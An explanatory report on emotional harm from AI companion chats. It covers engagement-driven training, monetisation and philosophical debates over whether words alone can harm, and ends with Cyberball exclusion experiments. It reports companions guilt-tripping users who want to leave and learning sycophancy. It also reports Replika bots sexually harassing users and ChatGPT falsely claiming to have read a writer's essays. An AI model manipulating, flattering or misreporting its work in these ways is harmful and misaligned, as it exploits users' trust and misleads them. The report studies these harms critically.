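# Psychological and emotional harm from words alone in AI companion chats

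## What AI companions are and which harms are in question

An AI companion is a chatbot that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. Some companies build apps only for that purpose, such as Replika and Character.AI. Others sell general assistants, such as ChatGPT, which many customers also talk to about their loneliness and quarrels. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) counts any AI system that provides companionship as a companion, whatever its designer intended. That broad definition is sensible because a person in distress does not check which kind of product she is using.

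AI companions reply mostly in text. Their replies can comfort users, but they can also manipulate, humiliate, seduce, threaten or wound them. People often answer complaints about these replies by saying that they are only words. This may mean that text cannot harm anyone, that something else caused the harm, or that the law should not intervene. Philosophers still dispute whether words alone can harm. This report covers written conversation and discusses voice, images and robots only for comparison.

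### How a companion produces a message

Every current AI companion runs on a large language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict the next fragment of a word. The model continues whatever text it is given. On its own, it has no name and no memory of earlier conversations. The app supplies the name and the memory by adding text before the user's message.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI characters that Meta offers on Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp work. The model's input joins a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the character instructions and the conversation so far into one text. The character instructions set out the persona, which includes a name, a manner and often a backstory. If a user with a companion called Mara types "I got the job", the model receives the operator's rules, a description of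 Mara as a teasing bookseller who adores the user, the recent conversation and the new message. It then writes what Mara would plausibly write next, and it does not keep running as Mara between messages.

A model can take in only so much text at once, so old conversation eventually drops out. Apps commonly get around this by storing notes about the user, such as a sister's name or an illness, and adding the relevant ones to the input. The companies advertise this memory heavily. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) went through five popular apps (Replika, Nomi, Paradot, HiWaifu and Linky) with a fixed script in November 2025 and recorded misleading claims about the characters' capabilities, including claims of "infinite" memory. Replika also shows a "diary" of what the character supposedly did and thought while the user was away. A stored note about the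 user's sister can lead to a cutting remark about her as easily as a kind question.

Training determines which of many plausible continuations the model favours. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two replies and pick the better one, a second program called a reward model learns to predict their picks, and developers then adjust the chat model until its replies score well. Meta's reward model assigns each reply a score r and learns from the pairs by a standard rule:

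P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two replies with equal scores are equally likely to win, and a lead of two points gives reply A about an 88% chance of winning. The meaning of the scores depends on what the people comparing the replies are asked. Meta's annotators ranked replies by how engaging they were. Meta also trained models to predict users' behaviour, and it selected training examples using predictions of whether a user would write again within ten minutes and whether they would give a thumbs-up.

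In week-long tests on randomly assigned users, seven of eight newly deployed models raised engagement, the project's own measure of success. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth (how regularly people used the characters at all) and 19.4% in depth (how much those people used them). The exception beat its predecessor in 70.7% of the reward model's comparisons on user traffic, far above the usual range, but depth of use fell by 2.9%. A higher score from the reward model therefore did not always lead to more use.

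Chai, a companion app with many kinds of characters, published a cruder and more direct method some years earlier. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that drafts several replies, normally four, scores each one, and sends the one with the highest score. Nobody had to rate replies by hand, because the basic version counted a reply as good if the user kept writing after it. Conversations were up to 70% longer on average than with the same chatbot without the scoring.

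That paper also compared scoring rules. Rewarding continuation alone lengthened conversations by 23.6% but raised the share of users still active after thirty days by only 12.1%. When the reward model also favored replies that users were unlikely to ask to replace, conversations lengthened by 16.8% and retention rose by 30.3%. So the replies that best prolong a conversation differ somewhat from those that best keep users coming back. These experiments used a small model that is long out of date, and they provide little evidence about what Chai runs today.

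It is unclear how many companion apps train on human feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) records that OpenAI said at ChatGPT's launch that it had used this method. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that Replika announced in 2023 that it intended to do so, but that there was no confirmation for other companions. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for models that serve well-being, holds that judgements made within a single session favour whatever feels supportive at that moment, often agreement or validation, even when the user is worse off later. Researchers call the habit that models learn from such feedback sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user instead of giving accurate answers or good advice.

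None of this training is meant to make companions cruel, but a reward for continued conversation is the same whether a user stays because she is enjoying herself or because she feels guilty about leaving.

### The products and how they earn money

Dedicated companion apps and general assistants run on similar technology. As *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026) describes the contrast, a companion has a persistent character and a continuing relationship with the user, whereas an assistant answers a question and the session ends. Replika gives each user one companion, an animated figure in its own room that the user can customise in great detail. Character.AI, Chai, Talkie and PolyBuzz offer a range of characters instead. An assistant acquires a persona only if the user asks for one, or gradually, as it remembers more conversations.

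The dedicated apps also use techniques from games. Rauh and colleagues found that Replika, Linky and Paradot give users virtual currency for opening the app each day, and that all three score the "relationship" in levels that unlock features such as greater intimacy. Of the 575 design features and messages the researchers flagged across the five apps, 171 presented the character as human-like, most often as having feelings or desires. Characters professed a bond with the user very soon after the first exchange. The researchers saw only the first hours of use, so their findings don't show how the apps behave after a year.

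Assistants lack most of these features, and people seem to return to them less often for company. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (Qian, Izumikawa and colleagues, 2025) examined web traffic for 110 platforms in early 2025. It found an average of 16 visits a month to platforms that mix romance, support and other uses, compared with 9 for general assistants in companion-like use. The gap is a rough estimate because the data cover websites far better than phone apps, and the researchers had to guess what fraction of assistant use was companionship.

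AI companion apps make money from subscriptions, small in-app purchases and advertising. Of these, advertising is most plainly tied to the time users spend in the app. The Chinese company MiniMax owns Talkie and its domestic version, Xingye. According to its draft listing document for the Hong Kong stock exchange, the two apps earned $18.75 million in the nine months to September 2025, about 60% of it from advertising, 35% from subscriptions and the rest from top-ups. MiniMax books advertising income when a user views or clicks an advertisement. Only about 1.4 million people paid anything in that period, while the apps averaged some 20 million active users a month, so most users brought in money chiefly by seeing advertisements. MiniMax attributes the growth of its consumer revenue partly to "higher user engagement". *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) notes that Chai and PolyBuzz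 also carry advertisements. Every time Rauh and colleagues opened a chat in HiWaifu, the app showed them a full-screen video that they could not skip.

A subscription rewards time less directly, because the fee stays the same however long the user talks. It rewards attachment, an emotional bond in which a person seeks closeness to the companion and is distressed by separation, because attached users renew. Some apps also cap the number of free messages, so users who want to continue the conversation have to pay. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) describes this as a developing way to get users to pay. Qian and colleagues found platforms that pay the creators of popular characters according to measures such as message count, which gives the people who write the personas an incentive to keep users talking as well. As part of an inquiry, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2025), the national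 consumer protection agency, sent orders to seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's parent, asking how they "monetize user engagement".

More time spent chatting does not always bring more profit, because computing costs rise with every conversation, as PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) points out. The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones* quotes the company's chief executive as putting average use at 80 minutes a day, close to TikTok's figure. *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) reports that monthly advertising revenue rose from $0.5 million to $2.5 million in thirteen months, but computing made up 45% of the company's costs and it was losing $8 million a month. By mid-October 2026 it had filed for bankruptcy protection, with a deadline of 17 December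 to find a buyer. Time spent chatting earns money only when it carries advertisements or leads to a purchase. A company under that pressure has a motive to press harder on its users, but this is not evidence that the motive produced any particular message.

### Why people respond socially to a program

Users of these products generally know that they are typing to software, but the oldest evidence in the field suggests that this knowledge does not protect them. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published a program called ELIZA. It searched the user's sentence for a keyword and fitted the rest into a template, so it might answer "I am unhappy" by asking how long the user had been unhappy. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him build the program for months, asked him to leave the room after a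 few exchanges so that she could continue in private.

The ELIZA effect takes its name from reactions like hers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) defines it as reading more understanding, empathy or intelligence into a program than its mechanisms justify, and connects it to a wider habit of anthropomorphism. In a classic study by the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, people who watched triangles and a circle move around a screen described pursuit, conflict and escape. Language suggests a mind much more strongly than a moving triangle does, because outside of computing nearly all fluent language comes from people.

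In the 1990s Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and colleagues at Stanford University tested whether people treat computers as they treat other people, in research known as "computers are social actors". They repeated social psychology experiments with a computer in place of one of the two people and checked whether the original findings held. In one experiment, participants worked through a lesson with a computer and then rated its performance. Those who entered their ratings on the same computer gave it higher ratings than those who used a different one, much as people soften a judgement when the person being judged is in the room. The participants were experienced computer users, and they denied that they would ever be polite to a machine. Nass's explanation was that words, turn-taking and a familiar role such as teacher trigger social habits that people follow without much thought, even when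 they hold no false beliefs about computers.

Scholars disagree about whether modern chatbots change this. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever hold that the impression of a speaker faded quickly with ELIZA but persists with today's models, which might mean the impression is now correct. Freire and colleagues answer that better performance could equally strengthen the old illusion. The disagreement matters less for the question of harm, because on either view the user responds as if to someone. The Stanford work undercuts the argument that people who know they are talking to a program cannot be hurt by it. It does not show that they are hurt, since giving a machine a generous rating is very different from grieving.

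### Five kinds of harmful words

Emotional manipulation uses guilt, fear, curiosity or neediness to influence a person in a way that bypasses their own judgement. In an invented example, a user writes that she is off to meet friends, and her companion replies, "Go, then. I'll sit in the dark wondering what I did wrong." The reply makes her feel bad about leaving without giving her a reason to weigh, such as her early start tomorrow. Researchers have studied goodbyes more closely than any other moment in these chats.

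Humiliation makes a person think less of themselves by mocking their body, ability or worth. For example, a man shares a poem with an AI companion, and it replies that it is easy to see why his wife stopped listening to him. Blunt criticism of the poem might have hurt as much, but it would have been about the poem rather than him.

Seduction means drawing a person into romantic or sexual intimacy, and it includes unwanted advances and false claims of love. For example, a widower asks his companion for a soup recipe, and it gives him one but adds that it has fallen in love with him and has never felt this way about anyone else. Many adults ask a companion for romance and enjoy it, so calling a chat seduction does not establish that it harmed anyone. The concern is with users who did not want the advance, or who believe the claim of love and arrange their lives around it.

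A threat is a warning of a bad consequence, made to frighten or control someone. For example, a student writes that he is going to delete the app, and the AI companion replies that his parents will then receive everything he has written in it. The threat works even if the app has no way to contact his parents, as long as he thinks it might.

Wounding means causing emotional pain by insult, rejection, betrayal or threat, whether or not lasting damage follows. For example, after months of affection, a woman writes that her biopsy result has come back, and her companion answers that it never cared about her and would like to talk about something else. This is wounding even though the companion hasn't mocked her or tried to get anything from her. Because wounding is defined by the pain rather than the technique, it overlaps with the other categories, and the remark about the poem is wounding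 too. None of the definitions here require the program to intend anything.

### How bad is bad

Courts and doctors require more than a painful message to call something a harm. Under the test Knox and colleagues use, a companion harms someone if that person is worse off overall than they would have been without it, or with a more responsibly designed one. For example, a lonely man's companion might lift his spirits but also sulk whenever he mentions his friends, so that he sees them less. He may well be better off than he was with no companion, but the companion has still harmed him under this test, because he would be better off if it didn't sulk. A study that compares users only with non-users would miss this harm.

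These harms also differ in severity. The mildest is momentary distress, such as shame, anger or sadness that lasts minutes or hours. Researchers can measure it with a mood questionnaire straight after the exchange. Damage to a person's life or relationships takes weeks or months to appear, and researchers can track it with trials and repeated surveys. It includes lost friendships, lost money and emotional dependence, which means relying on the companion to manage one's feelings so heavily that its absence is distressing or its use crowds out other activities. The most severe harms are clinical illness and death, for which the evidence comes from doctors, coroners and chat logs that families find afterwards.

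Causal evidence tends to get weaker as the harm gets more severe. Researchers can randomly assign volunteers to a rude chatbot, but no ethics committee would approve a trial testing whether a chatbot can drive people to suicide. For harms that severe, researchers have to rely on individual cases, where it is hard to separate the effects of the conversations from those of everything else happening in the person's life. Harm at one level also doesn't predict harm at another. Someone can cry over an insult and forget it within hours, and someone else can gradually become dependent through a long series of pleasant conversations.

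## The dispute over whether words alone can harm

People who dismiss a complaint about a companion chat as "only words" may be making any of five claims. These are easy to confuse, but a person can accept one and reject the others. The strongest version of each follows.

1. Words do not injure. A punch breaks a rib whatever the victim thinks of it, but an insult in a language she doesn't know leaves her untouched. Her own interpretation stands between the sentence and the pain, so the sentence alone has not hurt her.
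2. A machine means nothing by what it writes. To insult someone is to express contempt, and to promise is to take on an obligation. A program that predicts text has no contempt to express and no way to take on an obligation, so it can't insult, promise or betray.
3. The user knows that it is a program and can leave. Nobody makes her open the app, and she can close it in a second. If she keeps reading after a cruel reply, that is her choice.
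4. The harm comes from the user's prior condition. Millions of people read much the same replies and few of them come to grief. Those few must differ from the rest in something they brought with them, such as depression, isolation or psychosis.
5. Harmful words should still be lawful. Officials with the power to decide which private conversations are too harmful to have would do more damage than the conversations do, and they would take something away from the many adults who enjoy them.

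The claim about the law concerns what states should do, so evidence that people got hurt can't refute it on its own. The claim about prior conditions is largely a matter for doctors and statisticians. Philosophers have had more to say about whether words injure, whether machines mean anything by what they say, and what difference the user's knowledge makes.

### One message, three acts

Most of this debate relies on a distinction drawn by the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Langshaw Austin* (2012) describes as close to canonical. Suppose a user types that she is going to bed, and her companion replies, "Please don't leave, I need you." The locutionary act is saying these words with their ordinary meaning, a request to stay and a statement of need. The illocutionary act is what someone does in saying them, in this case pleading. The perlocutionary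 act is what someone brings about by saying them, which here might be that the user feels guilty, stays for another half hour and goes to work tired.

A speaker can use the same words to perform different illocutionary acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example "You'll be more punctual in the future", which could be a prediction, a command or a threat. A companion's "I need you" could likewise be a declaration of love or a reproach, and the user has to work out which from the rest of the conversation. *The Polite Liar* (2025) applies Austin's distinction to a language model that gives the time of a meeting without access to a calendar. According to the paper, the model produces a sentence, makes an assertion that claims knowledge, and leads the user to rely on it.

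Whether a language model can really assert or plead is controversial, because these acts seem to require a speaker with intentions. But a message can make a user feel guilty whether or not anybody pleaded with her. So even if a machine means nothing by its words, they may still harm her. Its lack of intentions would show at most that it did not do anything to her in the way that a person would have.

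### Words as acts and words as wounds

Long before companion apps existed, the American legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon argued in *Only Words* (1993) that pornography, harassment and racial hate speech are acts of intimidation, subordination and discrimination, and that the law should treat them as such. She pointed out that a "White Only" sign and the command "kill" to a trained attack dog are only words, yet people already count them as actions. She also helped draft an Indianapolis ordinance, which later failed in court, that defined pornography as the "graphic sexually explicit subordination of women". MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 22* notes on Langton stress that, under this definition, pornography is itself an act of subordination as well as a cause of it.

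Readers often took this for a metaphor until a group of philosophers used speech act theory to give it a literal sense, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Speech and Harm*. The most influential was Rae Langton, in a 1993 article. One of her examples is a legislator in apartheid South Africa who enacts the words "Blacks are not permitted to vote". The enactment itself ranks people and removes their rights, whatever else it causes. Langton extended the idea to pornography using two of Austin's categories, according to MIT's course handout *Langton*. Verdictives deliver a ruling, like a tennis umpire's "Fault!", and exercitives grant or remove permission. Langton argues that pornography does both, because it ranks women as inferior and legitimates certain behaviour towards them.

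The difficulty is that it is not obvious that pornographers have the necessary authority. An umpire's call of "Fault!" settles the point because the umpire has authority that a spectator lacks. Critics have raised other objections. *Pornography, speech acts and context* argues that what a speech act does depends on its context, and that Langton's defence of MacKinnon looks much less plausible once it takes context into account. According to *Be What I Say*, Langton cannot keep her account of pornography's content and also class pornography as a verdictive or exercitive in Austin's sense. *Is Pornography an Action?* holds that MacKinnon's own argument supports only the more traditional claim that pornography causes harm.

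Holdier and Weirich, in *AI Romance and Misogyny*, apply Langton's argument to AI romance apps. They leave open whether a chatbot's individual sentences count as speech, but hold that the app as a whole speaks, much as a transport authority issues commands through traffic lights. The app offers a partner who never refuses, never tires and has whatever personality the customer selects. They argue that this ranks women as "non-player characters", video game figures that exist only to serve the player, and gives users permission to treat partners that way. They consider this unjust even if no user ever behaves worse as a result. They suggest that the apps might gain authority from market dominance, from the backing of large technology companies, or simply from users going along with what the app presents as normal.

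This argument concerns women in general, most of whom never open such an app, so it doesn't show that a companion's words harm the person reading them. But authority matters for that person too. A man can easily ignore a stranger who tells him he has no talent, but if a companion has read his poems every night for a year, he may trust its judgment. Leuenberger points out in *How AI Companions Influence Who You Take Yourself to Be* that people form their self-image partly from what others tell them, so someone whom others call stubborn may come to believe it. A companion can now be one of those others. In Austin's terms, the man's lower opinion of himself is a perlocutionary effect, and it can be a harm even if the companion performed no act of subordination.

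Other writers of MacKinnon's period started from the injury itself. Richard Delgado proposed in 1982 that courts let victims of racial insults sue. Mari Matsuda described symptoms in the targets of racist speech, from a racing pulse and nightmares to high blood pressure. Both contributed to *Words That Wound* (1993). *The Force of Words*, a review essay, discusses that book together with MacKinnon's as a theory of "discursive violence". Matsuda would have restricted only hateful and degrading messages of racial inferiority aimed at a historically oppressed group. On this view, a slur can do more damage than ordinary rudeness because of the long history of exclusion behind it.

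The philosopher Judith Butler accepted in 1997 that slurs can injure but denied that they do so automatically. In Butler's reading, MacKinnon and Matsuda write as if uttering a slur were enough to put its target in a subordinate place, as a judge's sentence puts a defendant in prison. Butler argued that the target may instead shrug, answer back or take the word over, as gay activists did with "queer". Butler also held that a slur draws its force from its earlier uses more than from the person who utters it. This idea applies rather well to chatbots, because a slur that a language model reproduces from its training text carries the same history even without a hateful author. But many of the cruellest messages a companion could write contain no slur and would hurt because they draw on what the user has confided. Theories of hate speech explain little about such messages.

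### Stress and violence

In July 2017 the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett argued in The New York Times that if words can cause stress, and prolonged stress can cause physical harm, then some speech can be a form of violence. The Washington Examiner's *The latest idiotic attack on free speech* quotes her as writing that offensiveness "is not bad for your body and brain", because the stress is temporary and people learn from it. In a passage that Jacobs (2017) reproduces, she warned that chronic stress, by contrast, can make people ill, alter the brain and shorten lives. On these grounds she would have let the political scientist Charles Murray speak on campus and kept out the provocateur Milo Yiannopoulos.

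Within days, the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt and the free speech campaigner Greg Lukianoff replied to Barrett in *Why It's a Bad Idea to Tell Students Words Are Violence* (2017). They accepted her chain of causes but argued that it shows only that words can cause physical harm, not that words are violence. Giving students a lot of homework can also cause prolonged stress, they wrote, and nobody calls that violence. They added that a talk by Yiannopoulos would have been over in two hours, a point highlighted in Hot Air's *Why it's not a good idea to equate speech with violence* (2017). They excluded verbal threats from their argument, as a means of coercion that the law already forbids. A commentary in The Japan Times (2017) objected that Barrett had not proved that colleges can use science to decide which speech to accept. Barrett and Haidt later debated the question at Harvard Law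 School but did not reach agreement. Haidt defended hateful speech there as a necessary evil that prepares students for the outside world, according to Harvard Law School's *How tightly should hateful speech be regulated on campus*.

The two sides hardly disagree about whether words can harm. They disagree about whether to call words "violence", which matters mainly because people think violence justifies force or punishment in return. Haidt and Lukianoff's point about the two hours also applies much less to a companion that someone talks to every day, at home, about her own life. It doesn't follow that companions cause the kind of stress Barrett had in mind. A user whose companion is kind for a month and makes one cutting remark is not under prolonged stress. A companion that gives sulky replies every time the user mentions her friends comes closer, but it would take experiments and long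 follow-ups to find out whether this affects her health.

The fact that words must be interpreted does not show that they don't injure. A reader cannot choose not to understand a sentence in her own language, and she often feels hurt before she has had time to consider whether it was fair. She may be able to talk herself out of the hurt afterwards, which is Butler's gap, but she has still been hurt.

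### Harm that passes through the listener's judgement

Some harms depend on a decision by the listener. In 1972 the philosopher T. M. Scanlon proposed what he called the Millian Principle, after John Stuart Mill. It bars the state from restricting speech on the grounds that people are harmed by coming to hold false beliefs, or that harm follows when speech leads people to think an action worth doing and they do it. Scanlon argued that autonomous people cannot let the state decide what they should believe or how they should weigh their reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Speech* classes this as a limit on the laws a state may make. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's notes on Scanlon, the law may punish someone for ordering, threatening or bribing another person, since this changes the person's reasons, but not for helping him see reasons he already had.

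Suppose a companion argues that its user should leave a dull job, and he thinks it over, resigns and regrets it. He resigned on his own judgement, so under Scanlon's principle the state could not use his regret to justify a restriction. If the companion instead writes that it will stop loving him unless he resigns, it pressures him without showing him anything about the job. The principle doesn't seem to protect insults, because the pain they cause is neither a false belief nor an action. But it does seem to protect a companion's false declaration of love, because the harm begins with a false belief, which is an awkward result for a theory meant to respect people's judgement. Scanlon later conceded, in *Comment on Baker's autonomy and free speech*, that he had come to think the theory mistaken in important respects.

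Manipulation is the hardest case for the principle, because it influences a person's judgement without quite appealing to it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation*, the philosopher Robert Noggle imagines that Irving wants Tonya to do one thing rather than another. Irving can make her feel guilty or bad about herself, make her doubt her own judgement so that she relies on his, or let her know that he will sulk or withdraw his friendship if she refuses. Most of these tactics have everyday names, such as the guilt trip, gaslighting and emotional blackmail. Philosophers have three main explanations of what they share: they bypass reason, they trick the person, or they pressure her.

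"Please don't leave, I need you" fits all three explanations to some degree. The user may stay out of guilt without considering whether she wants to. The plea tricks her if it makes her feel guilty about suffering that nobody undergoes. It also pressures her by making it feel unkind to leave. I think trickery is the most revealing explanation for AI companions in particular. When a lonely friend says he needs company, his need is a real reason to stay, and telling her about it informs her judgement. If the program needs nothing, its plea only appears to give her such a reason.

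Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation more narrowly. *Online Manipulation* (2018) calls it hidden influence, and *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019) specifies that it covertly targets and exploits weaknesses in a person's decision-making. A user can read a plea in full, but the reason she received it is hidden. If the developers trained the model to favour replies that keep people writing, as Chai did with its scoring system, the plea uses her reluctance to seem unkind to keep her in the app. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* locates the harm in the loss of autonomy, but *Autonomy and online manipulation* replies that a manipulative technology need not reduce anyone's autonomy, and that researchers have to test whether it does. That objection seems right, because classifying a message as manipulative gives a reason to object to it but doesn't show how many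 users stayed against their better judgement.

A further problem is whether manipulation requires intention. On Noggle's account, a manipulator tries to make someone fall short of what the manipulator considers the proper standards for belief, desire or emotion. A language model may not be trying to do this. *Interpersonal Manipulation* questions this account and treats manipulation as a form of negligence, in which someone chooses a way of influencing others without caring whether it shows them any reasons. A company that selects replies by how long they keep people chatting fits that description closely, even if no employee ever thought of using guilt. A drawback of this broader account is that it also covers much ordinary advertising.

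### Whether a program can insult or promise

The claim that a machine means nothing conflates whether its text has meaning with whether the machine does anything with that text. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, sets out three standard arguments against meaning. The first is that words refer to things only if their user stands in the right causal relation to those things. The second is that an utterance has meaning only if a speaker intends to communicate. The third is that speakers must follow social conventions, which requires that they could have done otherwise. Mallory concludes that chatbot text is literally meaningless, though people can treat it as meaningful within a game of make-believe.

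Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, reply that "meaning is a low bar". An English sentence gets its meaning from the conventions of English, so a program without a mind can produce a meaningful one. Their main example is a conversation that the writer Amanda Guinzburg published in 2025, in which she asked ChatGPT to help choose essays to send to a literary agent. It praised pieces it had not retrieved, assured her that it was reading "every word", and quoted lines she had never written. Stone and Stojnić argue that people can call this output false or flattering only if they take it to mean something. Likewise, nobody could object to a companion's reply as degrading if it were only a string of marks. Their argument gives the chatbot's words the meaning a user needs in order to feel hurt by them, but it deliberately leaves aside whether the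 chatbot itself means anything.

Many philosophers deny that language models perform speech acts. Tiehen (2026) defends this view most thoroughly, in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*. Performing a speech act means intending that a listener recognise one's intention, which requires a theory of mind, an understanding of what other people think and why. Tiehen argues that this understanding is causal and that language models cannot learn causal relations, so they cannot perform speech acts. Models do fairly well on tests of theory of mind, but Tiehen replies that they must do so by a different mechanism from people. His conclusion depends on the premise that models cannot learn causal relations, which could turn out to be false.

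Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, take a middle position on whether chatbots make assertions. As evidence that they do, the paper notes that developers tune these systems to be informative, and that chatbots defend, explain and retract what they have written. It then considers doubts about whether chatbots understand their words, have beliefs and intentions, and can track what a listener thinks. It also discusses Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn's argument that a genuine asserter must have something to lose if caught saying something false, and that a chatbot apparently has nothing to lose. Williams and Bayne compare the chatbot to a toddler who answers "zoo!" when someone asks about her day. She has some of the abilities that assertion requires and others only in part, and they call her answer proto-assertion. On this view, it makes little sense to demand a yes-or-no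 answer about whether a chatbot asserts.

The answer may make little difference to the person who hears or reads the words. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) discusses an announcement over an airport loudspeaker. A computer's announcement informs passengers as well as an employee's identical one, even if the employee's counts as an assertion and the computer's is called only a "quasi-assertion". By analogy, a quasi-insult might hurt as much as an insult, though this is not a finding. Experiments on insults from machines test it directly.

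Promises are harder to treat this way, because a promise is supposed to bind someone. Suppose a companion writes "I'll always be here" and the company later closes the app. In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr (2025) observes that assertions, promises and orders create commitments to a particular person, but that with a chatbot nobody seems to be bound by them. He rejects the popular solution of treating the chatbot as its company's spokesman. Williams and Bayne also doubt it, since no one at the company wrote or approved the particular sentence. Löhr concludes that either these machines don't speak at all or people must widen their idea of responsibility. Even if strictly nobody made or broke the promise, the user may have turned down other friendships because she relied on it.

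### Feeling without believing

Fiction moves people who know it isn't real, so the objection that users know a companion is a program doesn't show that its words can't affect them. Mallory draws on the philosopher Kendall Walton, who held that readers and audiences play a game of make-believe, using the book or film as a guide to what to imagine. In one of Walton's examples, cracks in a rock happen to spell out a story about three bears, and people who come across it could laugh and cry even though nobody wrote it. Mallory reinterprets Weizenbaum's secretary in the same way. She could have wanted privacy with ELIZA without believing that it understood her, because she could have been imagining a listener while knowing there was none.

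Voinea, Register and colleagues (2026), in *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users*, apply this to companions and find users who describe themselves in these terms. One woman, who had made a boyfriend out of ChatGPT, said she didn't believe he was real, "but the effects that he has on my life are real". The title alludes to Goethe's novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther*. People reported more suicides among young men after the novel appeared, though its readers knew that Werther was invented. Krueger and Roberts (2024), in *Real Feeling and Fictional Time in Human-AI Interactions*, also hold that make-believe can involve real feeling, and argue that a responsive program can prolong or intensify a person's emotional state.

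Make-believe keeps pain at a safe distance for most people who watch a horror film, but Voinea and colleagues explain why companions offer less protection. Unlike a novel, a companion has no chapters or ending. It is available at any hour, looks like any other messaging app, remembers the user and comments on her actual life. They call this "leaky" fiction. A simpler difference is that the user is one of the characters, and the body or the poem under discussion is her own, whereas a novel's reader only watches one character humiliate another. Friend and Goffin (2025), in *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI*, similarly conclude that treating chatbots as fiction offers insight but doesn't remove the worries about dependency and exploitation.

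The user's remaining protection is her freedom to close the app. For a casual user, that is probably enough. It protects her less once she has become attached, because leaving then means losing something she values, and it protects her least from messages designed or selected to make leaving hard. Someone who defends those messages by citing her freedom to leave is relying on a freedom that the messages weaken.

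### Pain that nobody intended

If the pain is real and no speaker intended it, how much of it remains after reflection depends on what caused it. A man who is hurt because he thinks someone despises him is mistaken, and realizing this may help. But if he is hurt because a chatbot's reply made him wonder whether his wife really was bored, facts about language models won't answer that question. A user who has rearranged her life around a chatbot's declaration of love has lost time and perhaps money, whether or not the declaration was sincere.

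Philosophers commonly distinguish harming people from wronging them. A chatbot with no intentions may harm people without wronging them, as a storm does, but the company behind it can wrong them. Voinea and colleagues use a modest standard of moral responsibility, under which people must take care to avoid what a reasonably prudent person could foresee would contribute to harm. Novelists can foresee little about their readers and cannot change a book once people have bought it, but AI companies can monitor conversations, recognise recurring kinds of harm and alter the product at any time, as Replika did after its chatbots had sexually harassed users. So a company can be to blame for a reply that no employee wrote, wanted or could have predicted word for word. Holdier and Weirich draw a similar conclusion from broadcasting, where American rules have made stations responsible for unscripted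 swearing on live programmes because the stations control the transmission.

The same standard applies to the claim that the harm comes from the user's prior condition. By the test Knox and colleagues use, messages harm a user if he would have been better off without them, whatever his prior condition. If two people read the same reply and only the depressed one is harmed, that shows his depression mattered, but it doesn't show that the reply didn't. Similarly, a peanut harms only the diner with an allergy, but he would have been well without it. Voinea and colleagues cite critics who regard the blaming of AI companies as "a moral panic based on shaky evidence", and the critics may be right in a particular case. But a company that sells companionship to lonely people can't easily claim to be surprised that its customers are lonely. Voinea and colleagues also name children, teenagers and people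 with insecure attachment among those likely to confuse the fiction with reality.

None of this refutes the claim that harmful words should stay lawful. The New Republic's *Let Them Talk*, an essay critical of hate speech regulation, calls most of the arguments on its own side thoughtless, but there are better ones. Guilt and flattery are part of ordinary affection, and a rule broad enough to catch every manipulative message would also catch scenes that adults have asked for. Courts and legislators have to decide whether companion text counts as protected speech, and the answer may differ between countries. Their decision will not settle the moral question. Voinea and colleagues ask companies to test for foreseeable failures, watch for distress, and withdraw the product if grave harms keep recurring despite serious efforts. A company can do all of that without a law requiring it.

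## Experiments on insults and exclusion by machines

Psychologists have tested whether rejection hurts when people know it comes from a machine. If it doesn't, knowing that her companion is a program should protect a user from much of what it writes. Researchers have studied exclusion most thoroughly, because they can stage it in a few minutes without saying anything cruel. Experiments with insults have to stay fairly mild.

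### How Cyberball works

The standard experiment on exclusion grew out of a game of Frisbee. In Scientific American's *The Pain of Exclusion*, the psychologist Kipling Williams recalls joining two strangers in a game in a park. After a few minutes they stopped throwing to him for no apparent reason, and he felt foolish and hurt. He realised he could reproduce the episode in a laboratory because it had required no conversation or acquaintance. His first version used a real ball and two actors who ignored the participant. In 2000 he and his colleagues introduced a computer version called Cyberball. He describes the usual procedure in *Ostracism* (2007).

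1. The researchers tell the participant that the study concerns mental visualisation and that she will play a ball-tossing game with other people over the internet. They say that it doesn't matter who throws or catches, so nothing depends on how often she gets the ball.
2. She sees three animated figures on the screen, one of which is hers. When the ball reaches her, she clicks on the figure that should have it next. The program controls the other two.
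3. Everybody takes part at first. In the version that Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel demonstrate, each player throws and catches once, and the program changes its behaviour only from the fifth throw.
4. From then on, the program either gives her a fair share of the throws or stops throwing to her. The researchers assign participants to one version or the other at random.
5. The game ends after 30 to 50 throws, and she answers questions about how she felt.

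The questions usually cover four needs: belonging, control, self-esteem and meaningful existence (the sense that one's presence matters to anyone). A participant might rate how strongly they agree with the statement "I feel non-existent".

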